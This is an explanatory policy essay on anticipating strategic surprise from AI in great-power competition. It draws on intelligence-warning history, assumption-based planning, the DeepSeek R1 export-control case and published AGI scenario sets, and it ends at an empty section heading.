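# Using scenarios and observable indicators to anticipate strategic surprise from AI in great-power competition

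## What strategic surprise is and how AI can cause it

Strategic surprise is an unexpected development that overturns a government's core planning assumptions and forces a major response. The best-known case is the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941, and for decades scholars used the term mainly for attacks of that kind. Many now also apply it to revolutions, financial crises and new technologies. AI can cause strategic surprise because governments are basing military and economic plans on beliefs about how capable it will become, how soon, and who will have it, and some of those beliefs will turn out to be wrong. Most of the open literature is American and, where it deals with AI, usually treats China as the rival, so its examples are mostly surprises to the United States.

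### What makes a surprise strategic

In older usage, a strategic surprise required a perpetrator who meant to catch the victim off guard. That excluded the Iranian revolution of 1979, whose leaders wanted to depose the Shah and wrecked American strategy in the Persian Gulf as a by-product. Arnold's *Non-State-Led Strategic Surprise and U.S. Foreign Policy* instead defines strategic surprise by its consequences and sets three conditions. First, existing strategy did not allow for the event, either because senior policymakers had no warning or because they had warning and did not respond. Second, the event called the premises of that strategy into question. Third, it considerably affected the division of power in the international system or a major part of it.

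Officials often cannot tell at the time whether a surprise is strategic. The Atlantic Council's *The Challenge of Ascertaining a Strategic Surprise* (2017) gives the example of Tunisia, where protests in December 2010 startled Washington. The protests would have had no strategic consequences for the United States if they had ended with the fall of the Tunisian government. But a month later, the uprisings reached Egypt and threatened a president on whom American policy had relied for three decades.

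In *Anticipating and Navigating Strategic Technological Surprise*, a Hoover Institution paper, Langan Riekhof and Lin (2026) define a strategic technological surprise as a technology-related development that significantly and unexpectedly invalidates core planning assumptions, changes a strategic domain, and so requires a major response. They concede that this makes the label somewhat discretionary, since policymakers decide how to respond. An awkward result is that a government that dismisses a real shift in power has arguably not suffered a strategic surprise. Arnold's test of the effect on the division of power avoids that problem, but he admits that it is partly subjective and works only in retrospect. For planners, the useful part of either definition is the assumption, because they can write it down beforehand. A load-bearing assumption is a belief about the world whose failure would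 require a major change of plan.

### When in its life a technology can surprise

Langan Riekhof and Lin distinguish six ways a technology can surprise decision-makers, from its first appearance to its distant effects. The historical cases below are theirs. The AI cases are illustrations, not forecasts.

| Stage | Historical case | A form it could take with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Emergence | The discovery of prions in 1982 contradicted the view that infection needs DNA or RNA, and eventually forced changes in food and blood safety | A new training method makes the largest computing clusters unnecessary |
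| Timing | The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in August 1949, years before American estimates | Artificial general intelligence arrives halfway through a ten-year arms programme that ignored it |
| New application | Fighters in Ukraine turned hobby quadcopters into artillery spotters and grenade droppers | Hackers turn a commercial coding assistant against military networks |
| Diffusion | Electric light took almost 70 years to reach most American homes; smartphones and language models spread much faster | A rival's army puts commercial models into every headquarters within two years |
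| Delayed effects | The printing press took about half a century to spread across Europe, and later upset its power structures | Automation of office work changes what voters will pay for defence |
| Combination | The internet reached ordinary people only with personal computers, smartphones and wireless networks | Better models, cheap drones and satellite links together make an old air defence useless |

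Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that does most cognitive work at or above human level. Definitions vary, so two forecasts of its arrival may be about different things.

Before the Soviet Union's 1949 nuclear test, American officials knew that it wanted a bomb but expected it to succeed later. Langan Riekhof and Lin put the error at five years or more, while Arnold cites estimates that gave mid-1953 as the most likely date, an error of four years. Despite compelling evidence of the test, Defense Secretary Louis Johnson and Sidney Souers, President Truman's national security adviser, at first refused to believe it had happened, and Souers hoped that a reactor had blown up instead.

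Langan Riekhof and Lin think that emergence is now a less likely source of surprise, because so much research happens in the open, and that unplanned uses and slow systemic effects pose the greater risk. This reasoning suits published science better than it suits frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time, released or not. A company can train such a model and use it privately before outsiders learn what it can do, so the timing of new AI capabilities probably deserves more worry than the general ranking suggests. Observers can also overreact to false breakthroughs. Reports of a breakthrough are hard to tell from mistakes at first, and many that the media call revolutionary turn out to be hype. Langan Riekhof and Lin give the example of cold fusion, which would have transformed energy production had it worked.

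### Two explanations of failed warning

In *Pearl Harbor*, Wohlstetter (1962) explains why the United States was unprepared for the attack even though its intelligence services could read top-secret Japanese codes. She distinguishes signals from noise. A signal is a piece of evidence that points to an action or to an adversary's intention to take it, and noise is the irrelevant or inconsistent evidence around it. She argues that Washington missed the attack because the true signals were lost among "a plethora of irrelevant ones."

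The CIA's *Book review of Pearl Harbor* describes several things that made the attack hard to anticipate. Reports from Europe competed for attention with those from the Pacific. The United States had already gone on alert three times in 1941, in June, July and October. Only a few officials saw the decrypted Japanese messages, known as MAGIC. They saw them briefly, and each assumed that the others interpreted them the same way. Japan also practised denial and deception, hiding what was true and showing what was false. None of the last-minute lists of likely targets included Pearl Harbor. Some signals did not exist for most of the year because the Japanese General Staff resisted the plan until October.

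If this is the problem, the solution is to sort evidence better. Agencies should pool scattered evidence, give analysts time with it, and make them test it against more than one hypothesis, including ones they dislike. Wohlstetter expected this to help only so much, because she concluded that no source would ever provide certainty and that plans had to work without it. The CIA's reviewer, L. B. Kirkpatrick, thought this too gloomy, arguing that postwar reforms had removed many of the weaknesses she described. Later events favour Wohlstetter. The CIA's *Anticipating Strategic-Level Surprise* (2013), a training aid for analysts, lists the invasion of Czechoslovakia in 1968, the fall of the Shah and the attacks of 11 September 2001 among the episodes that people call intelligence failures.

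The political scientist Richard Betts argued in *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978) that major intelligence failures come mainly from the psychology of leaders, who often hear correct estimates and dismiss them. In *Surprise Attack* (1982), he applied this argument to the wars of the mid-twentieth century. Stalin had abundant warning of the German invasion of June 1941 but believed he could avert it by avoiding defensive measures that might look provocative.

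Leaders can have reasonable grounds for disbelieving a warning, such as an earlier false alarm. In May 1973 the Israeli command thought an Arab attack more likely than it did in October, when the attack came. Betts records that the chief of staff, General Elazar, lost credibility when the attack he warned of in May did not come, and could not persuade his colleagues in October, when he was right.

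More and better-sorted intelligence does little for a leader who will not believe it or a force that cannot move in time. American forces in the Philippines had nine hours' notice after Pearl Harbor, but their planes were still parked wingtip to wingtip when Japanese aircraft arrived. The remedy implied by Betts's diagnosis is to decide in advance how much evidence is enough to act on and what people will then do. He was sceptical of organisational cures such as devil's advocates and worst-case analysis, which he thought either demand time that leaders do not have or create new problems while solving old ones. Langan Riekhof and Lin still recommend a devil's advocate, but one who works beside the decision-makers and presses for contingency plans. That addresses the disbelief among decision-makers that Betts identified, but not their shortage of time.

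A warning can also fail between the analyst and the leader. Ikani (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, therefore separately scores the analysis, its passage through the organisation, and its political reception, each on a scale from full success to complete failure. Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine shows why a single score would mislead. American intelligence described it in detail beforehand, and the Biden administration accepted the warning. The French and German governments did not, partly because they remembered American claims about Iraq, and the head of Germany's foreign intelligence service was in Kyiv when the Russians invaded.

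All such histories face a serious objection. An article in War on the Rocks about the Hamas attack of October 2023 argues that the usual premise, that the victim had ample warning, invites hindsight bias because it has no benchmark for comparison. Historians start from a disaster and look back to find signals, but they seldom count how often similar signals appeared and nothing happened. This objection weakens Betts's case more than Wohlstetter's, because his needs the warning to have been good at the time, while hers already grants that it looked ambiguous.

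### Scenario, forecast, signpost, indicator and trigger

Planners can guard against hindsight by writing down beforehand what outside observers would see in each possible future. An invented example shows the terms they use.

A defence ministry assumes that its rival's best AI models will stay about nine months behind its own country's (the capability gap). Its planners test their plans against two *scenarios*, which are internally consistent accounts of how the future could go, not predictions. In one, the rival remains short of compute (the chips and processing capacity that train and run AI models) and the gap stays the same. In the other, the rival's engineers get far more out of the chips they have, and the gap shrinks to under three months by the end of 2028.

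A *forecast* gives a probability to a statement that someone can later check. The planners give the narrow gap a 20 percent chance. An *indicator* is a quantity or kind of evidence tracked over time. Theirs is the gap itself, measured every quarter on comparable tests. They also choose a *leading indicator*, which changes before the outcome it warns of. It is the amount of compute that rival laboratories need to reach a given score.

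A *signpost* is an observable event or change that shows which scenario the world is moving towards. The planners' signpost is a rival laboratory's release of a strong model that needed a tenth of the usual compute. A *trigger* is a level of an indicator, or of a probability, at which leaders take or review a decision. The planners and the minister agree that if the forecast reaches 40 percent, the minister will review within 30 days whether to bring forward spending on network defence.

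Then the release happens. The planners had judged it 60 percent likely in the narrow-gap scenario and 15 percent likely in the other. Dividing one by the other gives a likelihood ratio of 4, which measures how strongly the release supports the narrow-gap scenario. If the two scenarios cover all the possibilities, the odds of a narrow gap go from 1:4 to 4:4, the forecast rises from 20 to 50 percent, and the minister must hold a review. The measured gap may still be nine months that day. Had the planners thought the release equally likely in both scenarios, the ratio would have been 1 and the release would not have changed the forecast, however much press coverage it received.

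### Why warning of AI differs from warning of an attack

AI is a general-purpose technology. Like electricity, it spreads through many sectors, including the armed forces, and changes how each works. Warning methods developed to anticipate attacks, which require preparations that are expensive enough to make bluffing unattractive. Outsiders can detect many of these preparations. The CIA's *Strategic Warning* adds that a state can almost never hide major troop deployments completely, although it can often conceal the final move into position to attack.

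A technology that spreads through an economy is closer to what the CIA's 2013 training aid calls a tectonic transformation, a large change that accumulates over years or decades. The training aid draws on more than two dozen cases of surprise between 1939 and 2010. In most such transformations, people know what is driving the change but fail to grasp its scale, because the consequences are too widely distributed for anyone to watch them all. They often recognize it through a single event, which the CIA calls an epiphany.

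When AI erodes a country's lead, the change has no specific date. Someone can warn of it for years without anyone being able to score the claim, and a busy leader can put off acting for just as long. A warning of an attack next week, by contrast, can be checked the week after. A warning about AI becomes testable only when the planner attaches a quantity and a deadline.

Surprise from AI also has no single perpetrator, because thousands of companies, researchers and users produce it together. Langan Riekhof and Lin point out that technological disruption can occur without anyone intending it. The central question in warning of attack is what a rival's general staff wants, but answering it gives analysts only part of what they need to anticipate surprise from AI.

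Strategic surprise can also happen when there is no secret plan to steal. The Hoover Institution says many of today's surprises come from civilian laboratories and commercial firms, often in plain view. The Chinese model DeepSeek R1, for example, shocked American policymakers in January 2025 after months of visible papers and patents. But private firms hold much of the remaining evidence, including unpublished test results, chip orders and records of what customers do with a model. Intelligence services built to watch foreign armies may lack both the contacts and the legal authority to get it. Governments have to ask firms for it, buy it or pass a law requiring firms to share it.

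The older kind of warning still matters, because a state can hide or exaggerate a military AI programme, or use AI in an ordinary surprise attack. The Cuban missile crisis also combined slow and sudden change. Decades of progress in physics and rocketry made the missiles possible, and a covert Soviet operation put them in Cuba.

To anticipate strategic surprise from AI, planners first identify the assumptions that current plans depend on and develop scenarios in which some of them fail. They then choose signposts and indicators that would distinguish those scenarios, measure them, and make dated forecasts that they can score. They agree with decision-makers, before the evidence arrives, on what would trigger a response. They also rehearse that response and consider how a rival will interpret their actions.

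## Listing the assumptions a strategy depends on

A government can prepare for an assumption to fail only if it knows it is making that assumption, and few organisations write theirs down. Around 1990 RAND, an American research institute that does much of its work for the armed forces, developed assumption-based planning, a method for finding them. The US Army wanted to look 30 years ahead, and extrapolating from trends worked badly once the Soviet bloc began to collapse. *Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) sets out the method in five steps. Planners apply it to an existing plan to find where it could fail.

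### The five steps

Planners begin by listing the plan's assumptions, which Dewar and colleagues define as assertions about the future that underlie what an organisation does or plans to do. They leave truth out of the definition because insiders often mistake a judgement for a fact. The assumptions that matter are the "load-bearing" ones, a term Dewar introduced in the 2002 book *Assumption-Based Planning*. The 1993 report of the same title calls them "important".

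The Army's draft doctrine, for example, assumed that American troops would fight alongside those of other nations, but it did not depend on this, because the Americans would have operated in much the same way alone. The doctrine also assumed that American long-range weapons would work, and it made little sense if they did not.

The best place to look for assumptions is in statements that choose one real alternative over another. An army that decides to stress attack over defence must believe something about the world that makes attack the better choice. A promise of high-quality soldiers reveals no such belief, because no army would choose bad ones. The RAND team read the doctrine, interviewed its drafters and agreed with them on 23 assumptions, eight of which were not stated in the documents.

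The planners then ask which assumptions are vulnerable, meaning that a plausible event, even an unlikely one, could break them within the period of the plan. RAND researchers asked 16 colleagues, almost half of them serving officers, to imagine waking after 30 years' sleep and to guess the Army's new role after asking ten yes-or-no questions about the world. The questions showed which changes the group thought possible, and also the limits of its imagination. One question was whether a new military superpower had appeared, and the examples given were Russia, a rearmed Japan and Brazil, but not China.

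The third step is to attach unambiguous, hard-to-fake signposts to each vulnerable assumption. The RAND team found signposts fairly easy to identify for technology, because rivals demonstrate weapons before they field them. Political signposts were harder to identify, and a workshop tried and failed to name one incident that would show the Army turning away from overseas missions.

The last two steps produce shaping and hedging actions. A shaping action is meant to keep an assumption true (or to make it fail, if the planners would prefer that). A hedging action prepares for the assumption to fail. Dewar's example is a driver with an unreliable car, who can have it repaired (shaping) or join a breakdown service (hedging). Hedges take more work because planners have to treat a possible failure as certain and plan again from there. Dewar and colleagues recommend writing a scenario in which the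 assumption has already failed.

No ministry has the resources for every action its planners think of. Dewar and colleagues recommend acting at once in two cases: when a warning would come too late for the action to take effect, and when no warning is likely and the action would be too slow once the assumption has failed. Other actions can wait for a signpost. Dewar and colleagues also say that a clumsy hedge can undo a shaping action. For example, someone facing a wild animal should stand still and look fierce to prevent an attack (the shaping action), because backing away to get a head start (the hedge) may provoke one.

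The evidence that the method works is thin. Dewar and colleagues concede that nothing can prove in the short term that it works, and propose to judge it by whether planners find it useful. Dewar later described a manufacturer whose plans assumed the economy would keep growing. The head of planning seemed taken aback when RAND pointed this out in late 2000, and markets turned down before the company had fully considered that possibility. The example suggests that the method can find hidden assumptions, though in this case too late to help much.

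### A short AI strategy

The invented defence ministry described earlier expects its rival's best AI models to stay nine months behind. Its ten-year strategy consists of four choices. The ministry will rely on chip export controls, which it enforces with allies, to preserve the lead. It will judge the rival's strength from public tests of released models. It will put AI into headquarters and logistics first and into weapons later. It will revise the plan every four years.

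The planners quickly find that these choices rest on three assumptions: chip controls keep the rival behind, the best models are publicly known, and progress will be gradual. Each could prove wrong. Heim and Huang point out in *DeepSeek What the Headlines Miss* that leading American companies keep their best capabilities private, so public tests don't fully show what even the ministry's own side can do.

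The assumption that progress will be "gradual" could fail even without a sudden breakthrough. The Washington think tank CSIS, in *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, cites estimates that algorithms improve threefold a year and computing resources 4.6-fold, which together make 13.8-fold a year, or more than 36,000-fold over four years. CSIS calls its extrapolation highly oversimplified, and 36,000 times the effective input does not make a model 36,000 times as capable. Still, steady growth at anything like that rate could make the plan obsolete before its first review. Similarly, *America Should Assume the Worst About AI* (Chorev and Predd, 2025) observes that American leaders could foresee many of the forces behind the 11 September attacks, the Arab revolutions and the invasion of Ukraine, but mostly did not plan for the hardest forms these might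 take.

### Four kinds of surprise as a check for gaps

The ministry's three assumptions all concern technology, which is what people writing an AI strategy tend to think about. A checklist from outside the field can show what they have missed. CSIS's *Coping with Surprise in Great Power Conflicts* (2018) names four kinds of surprise: strategic (in the narrow sense of a surprise attack), technological, doctrinal and diplomatic.

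*This Isn't the Surprise You Were Expecting* (Cancian, 2018) gives historical examples of each kind of surprise. In 1941, Americans thought a direct Japanese attack would be suicidal, but Japan's leaders thought their empire's survival depended on it. Technological surprise can come from one's own equipment. American torpedoes in the Second World War ran too deep and failed to explode, and senior officers blamed the crews. Doctrinal surprise comes from a new use of familiar technology. In 1940, France had more and better tanks than Germany but lost to an army that combined them differently with radios, aircraft and motorised infantry. In 1914, Italy surprised its allies Germany and Austria-Hungary diplomatically by refusing to support them, and it joined the other side a year later.

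Cancian also wrote 18 short vignettes of future surprises, which he does not offer as predictions. Breaking Defense's *US Must Overcome ‘Hubris’ And Prepare For Surprise* (2018) describes one in which Russia locates American submarines by searching huge amounts of data for the faint marks they leave on the sea's surface. Until it is too late, the Navy refuses to believe that anything but sonar could be tracking them. In another, Panama gives in to Chinese pressure during a crisis and closes its canal to American warships.

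The submarine vignette is more useful for AI planners because the assumption that fails in it, that submarines can hide, would appear in a navy's plans but not in an AI strategy. The ministry should therefore look in all its major plans for assumptions that AI could break.

Going through the four kinds adds three assumptions to the ministry's list, which make up the last three rows below.

| Assumption | What would break it | What the failure would cost |
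|---|---|---|
| Chip controls keep the rival behind | The rival's engineers do more with fewer chips, smugglers evade the controls, or Chinese-made chips catch up | The lead disappears before the ministry has used it, and spending on network defence has to come years early |
| The best models are publicly known | A laboratory keeps its strongest model for internal use | Threat estimates are out of date, and defences tested against public models fail |
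| Progress will be gradual | A new training method, or AI that speeds up AI research, compresses years into months | Equipment is obsolete on delivery |
| A rival that is behind will wait (strategic) | Its leaders decide that their chances will only get worse | War begins before the ministry's AI programmes deliver anything |
| The rival will use AI as we do (doctrinal) | Its army gives cheap drones and ordinary models to small units | A better-equipped force loses the first battles and rewrites its doctrine under fire |
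| Allies will keep enforcing the controls (diplomatic) | An ally that makes chipmaking tools strikes its own deal with the rival | The controls leak, and the rival catches up sooner |

The rival here is China. A Chinese planner could draw up a similar table, with an assumption about how soon domestic factories can replace foreign chips.

Cancian designed his typology for wars between great powers, so it covers surprises that no enemy plans poorly. The assumption that "progress will be gradual" is a poor fit, and a domestic backlash against AI would not fit at all. The people who check the list can also overlook assumptions. *Why the US Will Continue to Suffer Surprise Attacks*, in The Diplomat, quotes Cancian's warning that red teams, groups that play the adversary, often come from the same professional community as the people they test and share many of their assumptions. Dewar suggests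 showing the list to a newcomer with a note that these are all the load-bearing assumptions the planners could think of, since people like to add something obvious that was forgotten.

The assumptions also affect one another. If an ally stops enforcing the controls, the assumption about chips is likely to fail too. Dewar and colleagues advise planners to examine each failure separately unless a combination clearly needs special attention, because six possible failures can combine in 63 ways (2⁶ − 1). This pair needs that attention, and such exceptions may be common for AI because many assumptions depend on the same few chips, companies and allies.

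The planners already have a signpost for the first row, a strong Chinese model trained on a tenth of the usual compute. As a shaping action, the ministry pays for more export inspectors. As a hedge, it draws up the contracts for network defence now so it can sign them quickly. It should do this discreetly, because an ally that hears the ministry is preparing for the controls to fail may decide they are no longer worth the lost sales.

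### The DeepSeek R1 case

The assumption about chips has already had a public test. On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek, a Chinese AI laboratory owned by the hedge fund High-Flyer, released R1, a model that reasons through a problem before answering. R1 roughly matched the American company OpenAI's o1 and cost one twenty-seventh as much to use, according to Lawfare, a national-security publication. A week later the chip designer Nvidia lost $589 billion in market value in a day, according to Mok's *Taking Stock of the DeepSeek Shock*.

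Langan Riekhof and Lin say that R1 overturned the assumption that China could not produce advanced, globally competitive AI at scale. They trace this assumption to a more technical one, that better hardware is always the answer. Chinese engineers who could not get the best chips tailored their software to the chips they had. This decades-old technique had fallen out of favour as computing power became cheap.

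Much of the evidence was public beforehand. DeepSeek described some of its main efficiency methods in a paper on its V2 model in May 2024. In November it released a preview of R1 with test results. In December it published V3, the model on which it built R1, and reported V3's training cost. In Stanford HAI's *How Disruptive Is DeepSeek?* (2025), the computer scientist Christopher Manning says R1 was no surprise to anyone who was actively following open-source AI.

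Researchers had read the papers and knew that the cost of a given level of performance had been falling for years. According to Langan Riekhof and Lin, officials did not talk to researchers often enough to learn this. But the two groups' expectations may have differed less than this suggests. CSIS judges that the low cost fit the trend and that the surprise was that a Chinese laboratory achieved it. Russ Altman, a bioengineer writing alongside Manning, called the savings from software "unexpected". All these judgements date from after the release, so hindsight may have biased them. A forecast dated November 2024 would be better evidence of what researchers expected.

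In October 2022 the United States restricted exports of chips that exceeded limits on both processing power and interconnect speed, which is how fast chips exchange data. According to CSIS, American officials inferred that Chinese buyers would be limited to a chip from 2017, and that Nvidia would need years to design a better one that complied. They did not realise that Nvidia could slow the connections on finished A100 chips by blowing tiny fuses, without reducing their processing power. Nvidia sold these chips as the A800, and soon afterwards released the H800, a lightly re-engineered version of its next chip. DeepSeek says it trained V3 on H800s.

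Former officials told CSIS that the government knew by December 2022 that the controls would not work as intended, but it did not change them until October 2023, ten months later. The V2 paper came eight months before R1, and the preview came only two months before it. By Dewar and colleagues' test, a government that needed ten months to change a rule had to begin its response before either signpost appeared.

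### Which assumption did R1 break?

Analysts disagree about how much DeepSeek's R1 changed, largely because the assumption that chip controls keep China behind combines two beliefs. The first is that the controls stop China from getting good chips, and the second is that China cannot build strong models without such chips.

Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) questions whether China needs the chips, arguing that the controls may be speeding up Chinese progress by pushing engineers to use computing power more efficiently. RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) argues that China does need them and calls for stronger controls. It notes that DeepSeek operated Asia's first cluster of 10,000 A100 chips, bought before the controls, and may owe its efficiency to experiments run on that cluster. Heim and Huang add that a method that lets a small laboratory catch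 up also lets a company with more chips move further ahead.

Chinese executives disagree too. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said his company needed four times the computing power to get comparable results, and that its problem was the chip embargo and never money. Ren Zhengfei, founder of the chip designer Huawei, told Xi Jinping in February 2025 that his worries about the controls had eased. He said he was leading a network of companies that would make China more than 70 percent self-sufficient in semiconductors by 2028. Ren had products to promote, which is a reason to give Liang's less flattering account more weight.

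The most widely quoted figure, $5.576 million for DeepSeek's V3 model, exaggerated the shock. It comes from the 2,788,000 hours of chip time that DeepSeek reported, priced at $2 an hour. Gregory Allen of CSIS told Congress that it covered only the final successful training run, not the hundreds of experiments before it. The consulting firm SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek and its parent had spent $1.63 billion on servers. That spending supported far more than one model, so the two figures don't measure the same cost, but it suggests that DeepSeek was not working with a small budget.

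A year after DeepSeek released R1, Tufts University's *What We've Learned from the DeepSeek AI Shock, a Year Later* reported that American firms still led in chips, model quality and sales, and that Nvidia's shares had risen far above their old level. If a strategic surprise has to shift the balance of power, R1 may not have been one, though later Chinese models and better measurements of the American lead could change that conclusion.

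R1 is good evidence that the first controls leaked, but much weaker evidence on whether China could keep up without good chips, because DeepSeek had thousands of them. The ministry should therefore split the first row of its table into two assumptions, one that the controls are not leaking and one that good chips matter as much as it thought. If the first is wrong, which smuggling cases and chip sales would indicate, the ministry can tighten the controls. If the second is wrong, tighter controls will not help much and the ministry needs its hedge. It can check the second assumption with the leading indicator it already tracks, the compute that Chinese laboratories need to reach a given score.

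## Building a set of scenarios

The invented ministry's six vulnerable assumptions could fail in 63 different combinations, far more than it can plan for. It needs a handful of scenarios that differ in ways that would change its decisions. Planners can cross a few large uncertainties in a matrix, start from end states and ask what would lead to each, or write out one future in detail, with dates. Since 2025, American writers on AI have produced a prominent example of each method.

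### Eight worlds from three questions

In the Foreign Affairs article *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Sullivan and Feldman (2026) derive eight possible "worlds" from three questions. Jake Sullivan was President Biden's national security adviser, and Tal Feldman built AI systems for the US government. They argue that confident AI policies rest on hidden assumptions about which world we live in.

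The first question is whether AI will reach superintelligence, meaning AI that far outpaces humans and can keep improving itself. The alternative is "bounded and jagged" AI, which excels at some tasks, struggles with others and runs into limits, at least for a while. If superintelligence is possible, even a narrow lead could be decisive.

They then ask how hard it is to catch up with a breakthrough. Rivals might steal a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), find ways to train on older chips, or use distillation (training a weaker model to imitate a stronger one). Catching up is hard if the frontier depends on hardware, data and expertise that are much harder to copy than software.

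The last question is whether China is racing for the frontier or investing in adoption because it expects to imitate American advances later. The three questions have two answers each, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 worlds. The probabilities in the table are invented.

| World | Conditions | Main task for Washington | Probability if the answers are independent | Probability if China's choice depends on AI progress |
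|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | Superintelligence, hard to copy, China racing | Reach the frontier first without losing control of the technology | 0.15 | 0.21 |
| Two | Superintelligence, hard to copy, China not racing | Protect the lead and persuade others to trust it | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| Three | Superintelligence, easy to copy, China racing | Prepare the country for dangerous AI in many hands | 0.10 | 0.14 |
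| Four | Superintelligence, easy to copy, China not racing | Decide whether to race, and use any brief lead to build defences | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| Five | Bounded AI, hard to copy, China racing | Fund research for the long term and get systems into use early | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| Six | Bounded AI, hard to copy, China not racing | Use a comfortable lead for safety and shared prosperity | 0.15 | 0.21 |
| Seven | Bounded AI, easy to copy, China racing | Spread American systems abroad before China spreads its own | 0.10 | 0.06 |
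| Eight | Bounded AI, easy to copy, China not racing | Make American and allied systems the default infrastructure | 0.10 | 0.14 |

China races in both World One and World Seven, yet the two call for nearly opposite policies. In World One, Washington might launch a second Manhattan Project, with military-style secrecy and expanded powers over industry. It would tighten export controls as far as it could enforce them and guard model weights against theft. In World Seven, secrecy gains little because rivals copy everything. Washington might do better to give away or widely license safe versions of important models, and to finance data centres abroad so that other countries run on American systems.

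Changing one answer at a time shows which uncertainty a policy depends on. If China stops racing in World One, the result is World Two. Emergency mobilisation is probably unnecessary there, and the United States can slow down unilaterally while safety work catches up. The main problem for the United States is that other countries will be uneasy about so much American power.

If China keeps racing but breakthroughs become easy to copy, the result is World Three. A single national laboratory adds little security, since others soon have whatever it builds, and investors may not pay for research that competitors get almost free. Sullivan and Feldman would still favor racing, but defensively, with heavy spending on protecting networks, infrastructure and the population. They think a deal with China to restrain development would remain hard to enforce, though the shared danger might make one easier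 to reach.

Planners sometimes need to know the reason for an answer as well as the answer. In World Three, chip controls are almost useless if China has good chips of its own, but they can delay its progress if it is catching up through theft or distillation. The ministry faced a similar problem after R1, when it had to separate the belief that controls work from the belief that chips matter.

In World Four, the United States might hold back from the frontier to avoid setting off a race, but it would risk China racing in secret. In the four worlds without superintelligence, loss of control is a smaller worry, and more depends on who deploys useful systems widely. Sullivan and Feldman compare World Eight to the contest over 5G mobile networks, whose outcome depended on deployment and scale.

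### What the probabilities add

Suppose the ministry's planners assign a probability of 0.5 to superintelligence, 0.6 to catching up being hard, and 0.5 to China racing. If the three are independent, World One has a probability of 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.15.

The three probabilities are probably not independent. Sullivan and Feldman expect Beijing's choice to depend partly on how fast it thinks AI is progressing, and they say China would probably start racing "overnight" if the United States reached superintelligence. If China races with probability 0.7 when superintelligence looks reachable and 0.3 when it does not, the overall probability that it races stays at 0.5. But World One rises from 0.15 to 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.21, and World Two, where the United States is alone at the frontier, falls from 0.15 to 0.09. Planners who treat the three probabilities as independent will therefore underestimate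 the chance of an arms race and overestimate the chance of an easy American win.

Even this version is simplified, because Beijing will respond to what it believes about AI, and those beliefs may be wrong. American policy also affects the answers. For example, tighter export controls make it harder for China to catch up.

Sullivan and Feldman advise policymakers to pick a base case, the world they think most likely, and test each major policy against it. They should then ask what would prevent or soften the worst outcomes in the most dangerous worlds, even if those worlds are unlikely. This leads to a hedged strategy that fits the base case but can survive the others. To build one, policymakers identify which policies work in several worlds, which they could reverse, and which would do damage if the base case turned out to be wrong. Sullivan and Feldman also want policymakers to have a plan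 ready for every world and intelligence agencies to update the odds of each.

The invented numbers show a problem with planning around a base case. Worlds One and Six tie at 0.21, though One is a desperate race and Six is a comfortable lead. Whichever the planners choose, they have about a four in five chance of being wrong. It is often more useful to add up the probabilities of the worlds in which a particular policy would help. Protecting model weights matters most in the four worlds where catching up is hard, which total 0.6 in either column. A Manhattan Project fits only World One, so the argument for it depends on a probability of about a fifth and on how bad it would be to lose that race.

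This kind of matrix suits a government choosing among policies whose value depends on two or three uncertainties it can name. It describes mixed cases less well. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, finds that China's approach to AGI is messy and still developing. AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing, but it does not guide China's AI community as it does Silicon Valley's. This approach is hard to classify as either racing or not racing. Sullivan and Feldman acknowledge that each axis is a spectrum, and suggest thinking in probabilities along it. The matrix also has no dates, so a planner cannot use it to judge whether there will be time to switch policies.

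### Working back from end states

In the RAND report *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*, Pavel, Ke and colleagues (2025) also describe eight futures, but sort them by outcome. They define AGI as AI that can perform any intellectual task humans can. The two axes are how centralised AGI development is and who gains power from it.

| | The United States gains | Its adversaries gain | Both lose power | AGI development stops |
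|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several actors race | Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads | Cold War 2 | The Wild Frontier | The Corked Bottle |
| One actor leads | The New '90s | Authoritarian Advantage | The AGI Coup | Mushroom Cloud Computing (war) |

Pavel and colleagues at RAND reviewed the literature, drafted scenarios, tested them in 26 interviews with AI researchers and geopolitical thinkers, and revised them. They looked for the futures with the largest effects rather than the most likely ones. Each scenario has a short description of the outcome, followed by the assumptions that would have to hold for it to happen. This is assumption-based planning in reverse, since they start with an outcome and look for what could produce it.

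Scenarios with the same outcome can depend on different facts. The United States comes out ahead in both the Multilateral Coalition and the New '90s. In the Multilateral Coalition, AI helps defenders as much as attackers, so the United States and its allies can let it spread widely among themselves. In the New '90s, AI is much better at finding security flaws than at fixing them, and the US government takes direct control of development. A ministry hoping for American leadership would therefore want to know whether AI favours attack or defence, which Sullivan and Feldman's three questions do not cover.

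The cost of building AGI separates two of the worse outcomes. In Cold War 2, AGI stays expensive, so only large firms and states can afford it, and the United States and China settle into a standoff. In the Wild Frontier, it becomes cheap, so companies, criminals and political radicals can all have it, and governments have to deal with many of them at once.

Working back from end states best suits planners who already know which outcomes they most want to prevent or bring about. It can also produce scenarios that a matrix of trends would probably miss. In the Corked Bottle, for example, a serious AI accident leads to a treaty that restricts AGI development and allows monitoring of data centres, but both the United States and China quietly cheat.

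This method is weak because its columns are outcomes, so nobody can observe today which one the world is in. Pavel and colleagues also say that their two axes are not fully independent, because geopolitical decisions affect how centralised development becomes. They assume that AGI is possible and transformative, so their scenarios cannot help a ministry test that belief. CNAS questions part of this assumption, arguing that a country with AGI would still have to turn it into wealth and military strength, and might fail.

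The choice of outcomes also reflects whose future is at stake. RAND's columns concern the United States and its adversaries. There is no column for both gaining at everyone else's expense, because Pavel and colleagues treat that as a variant of the first two. For a ministry in Paris or Delhi, it might be the most important case. *Advanced AI Possible Futures*, a European set from the Centre for Future Generations, arranges its scenarios by the speed of AI progress and the concentration of development, and gives each one two endings. In the scenario called Plateau, AI stalls, American investment dries up, and Europe builds on smaller, cheaper models adapted to local languages. That is an opportunity for Europe, though an American planner might see it as a disappointment.

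### One future in detail

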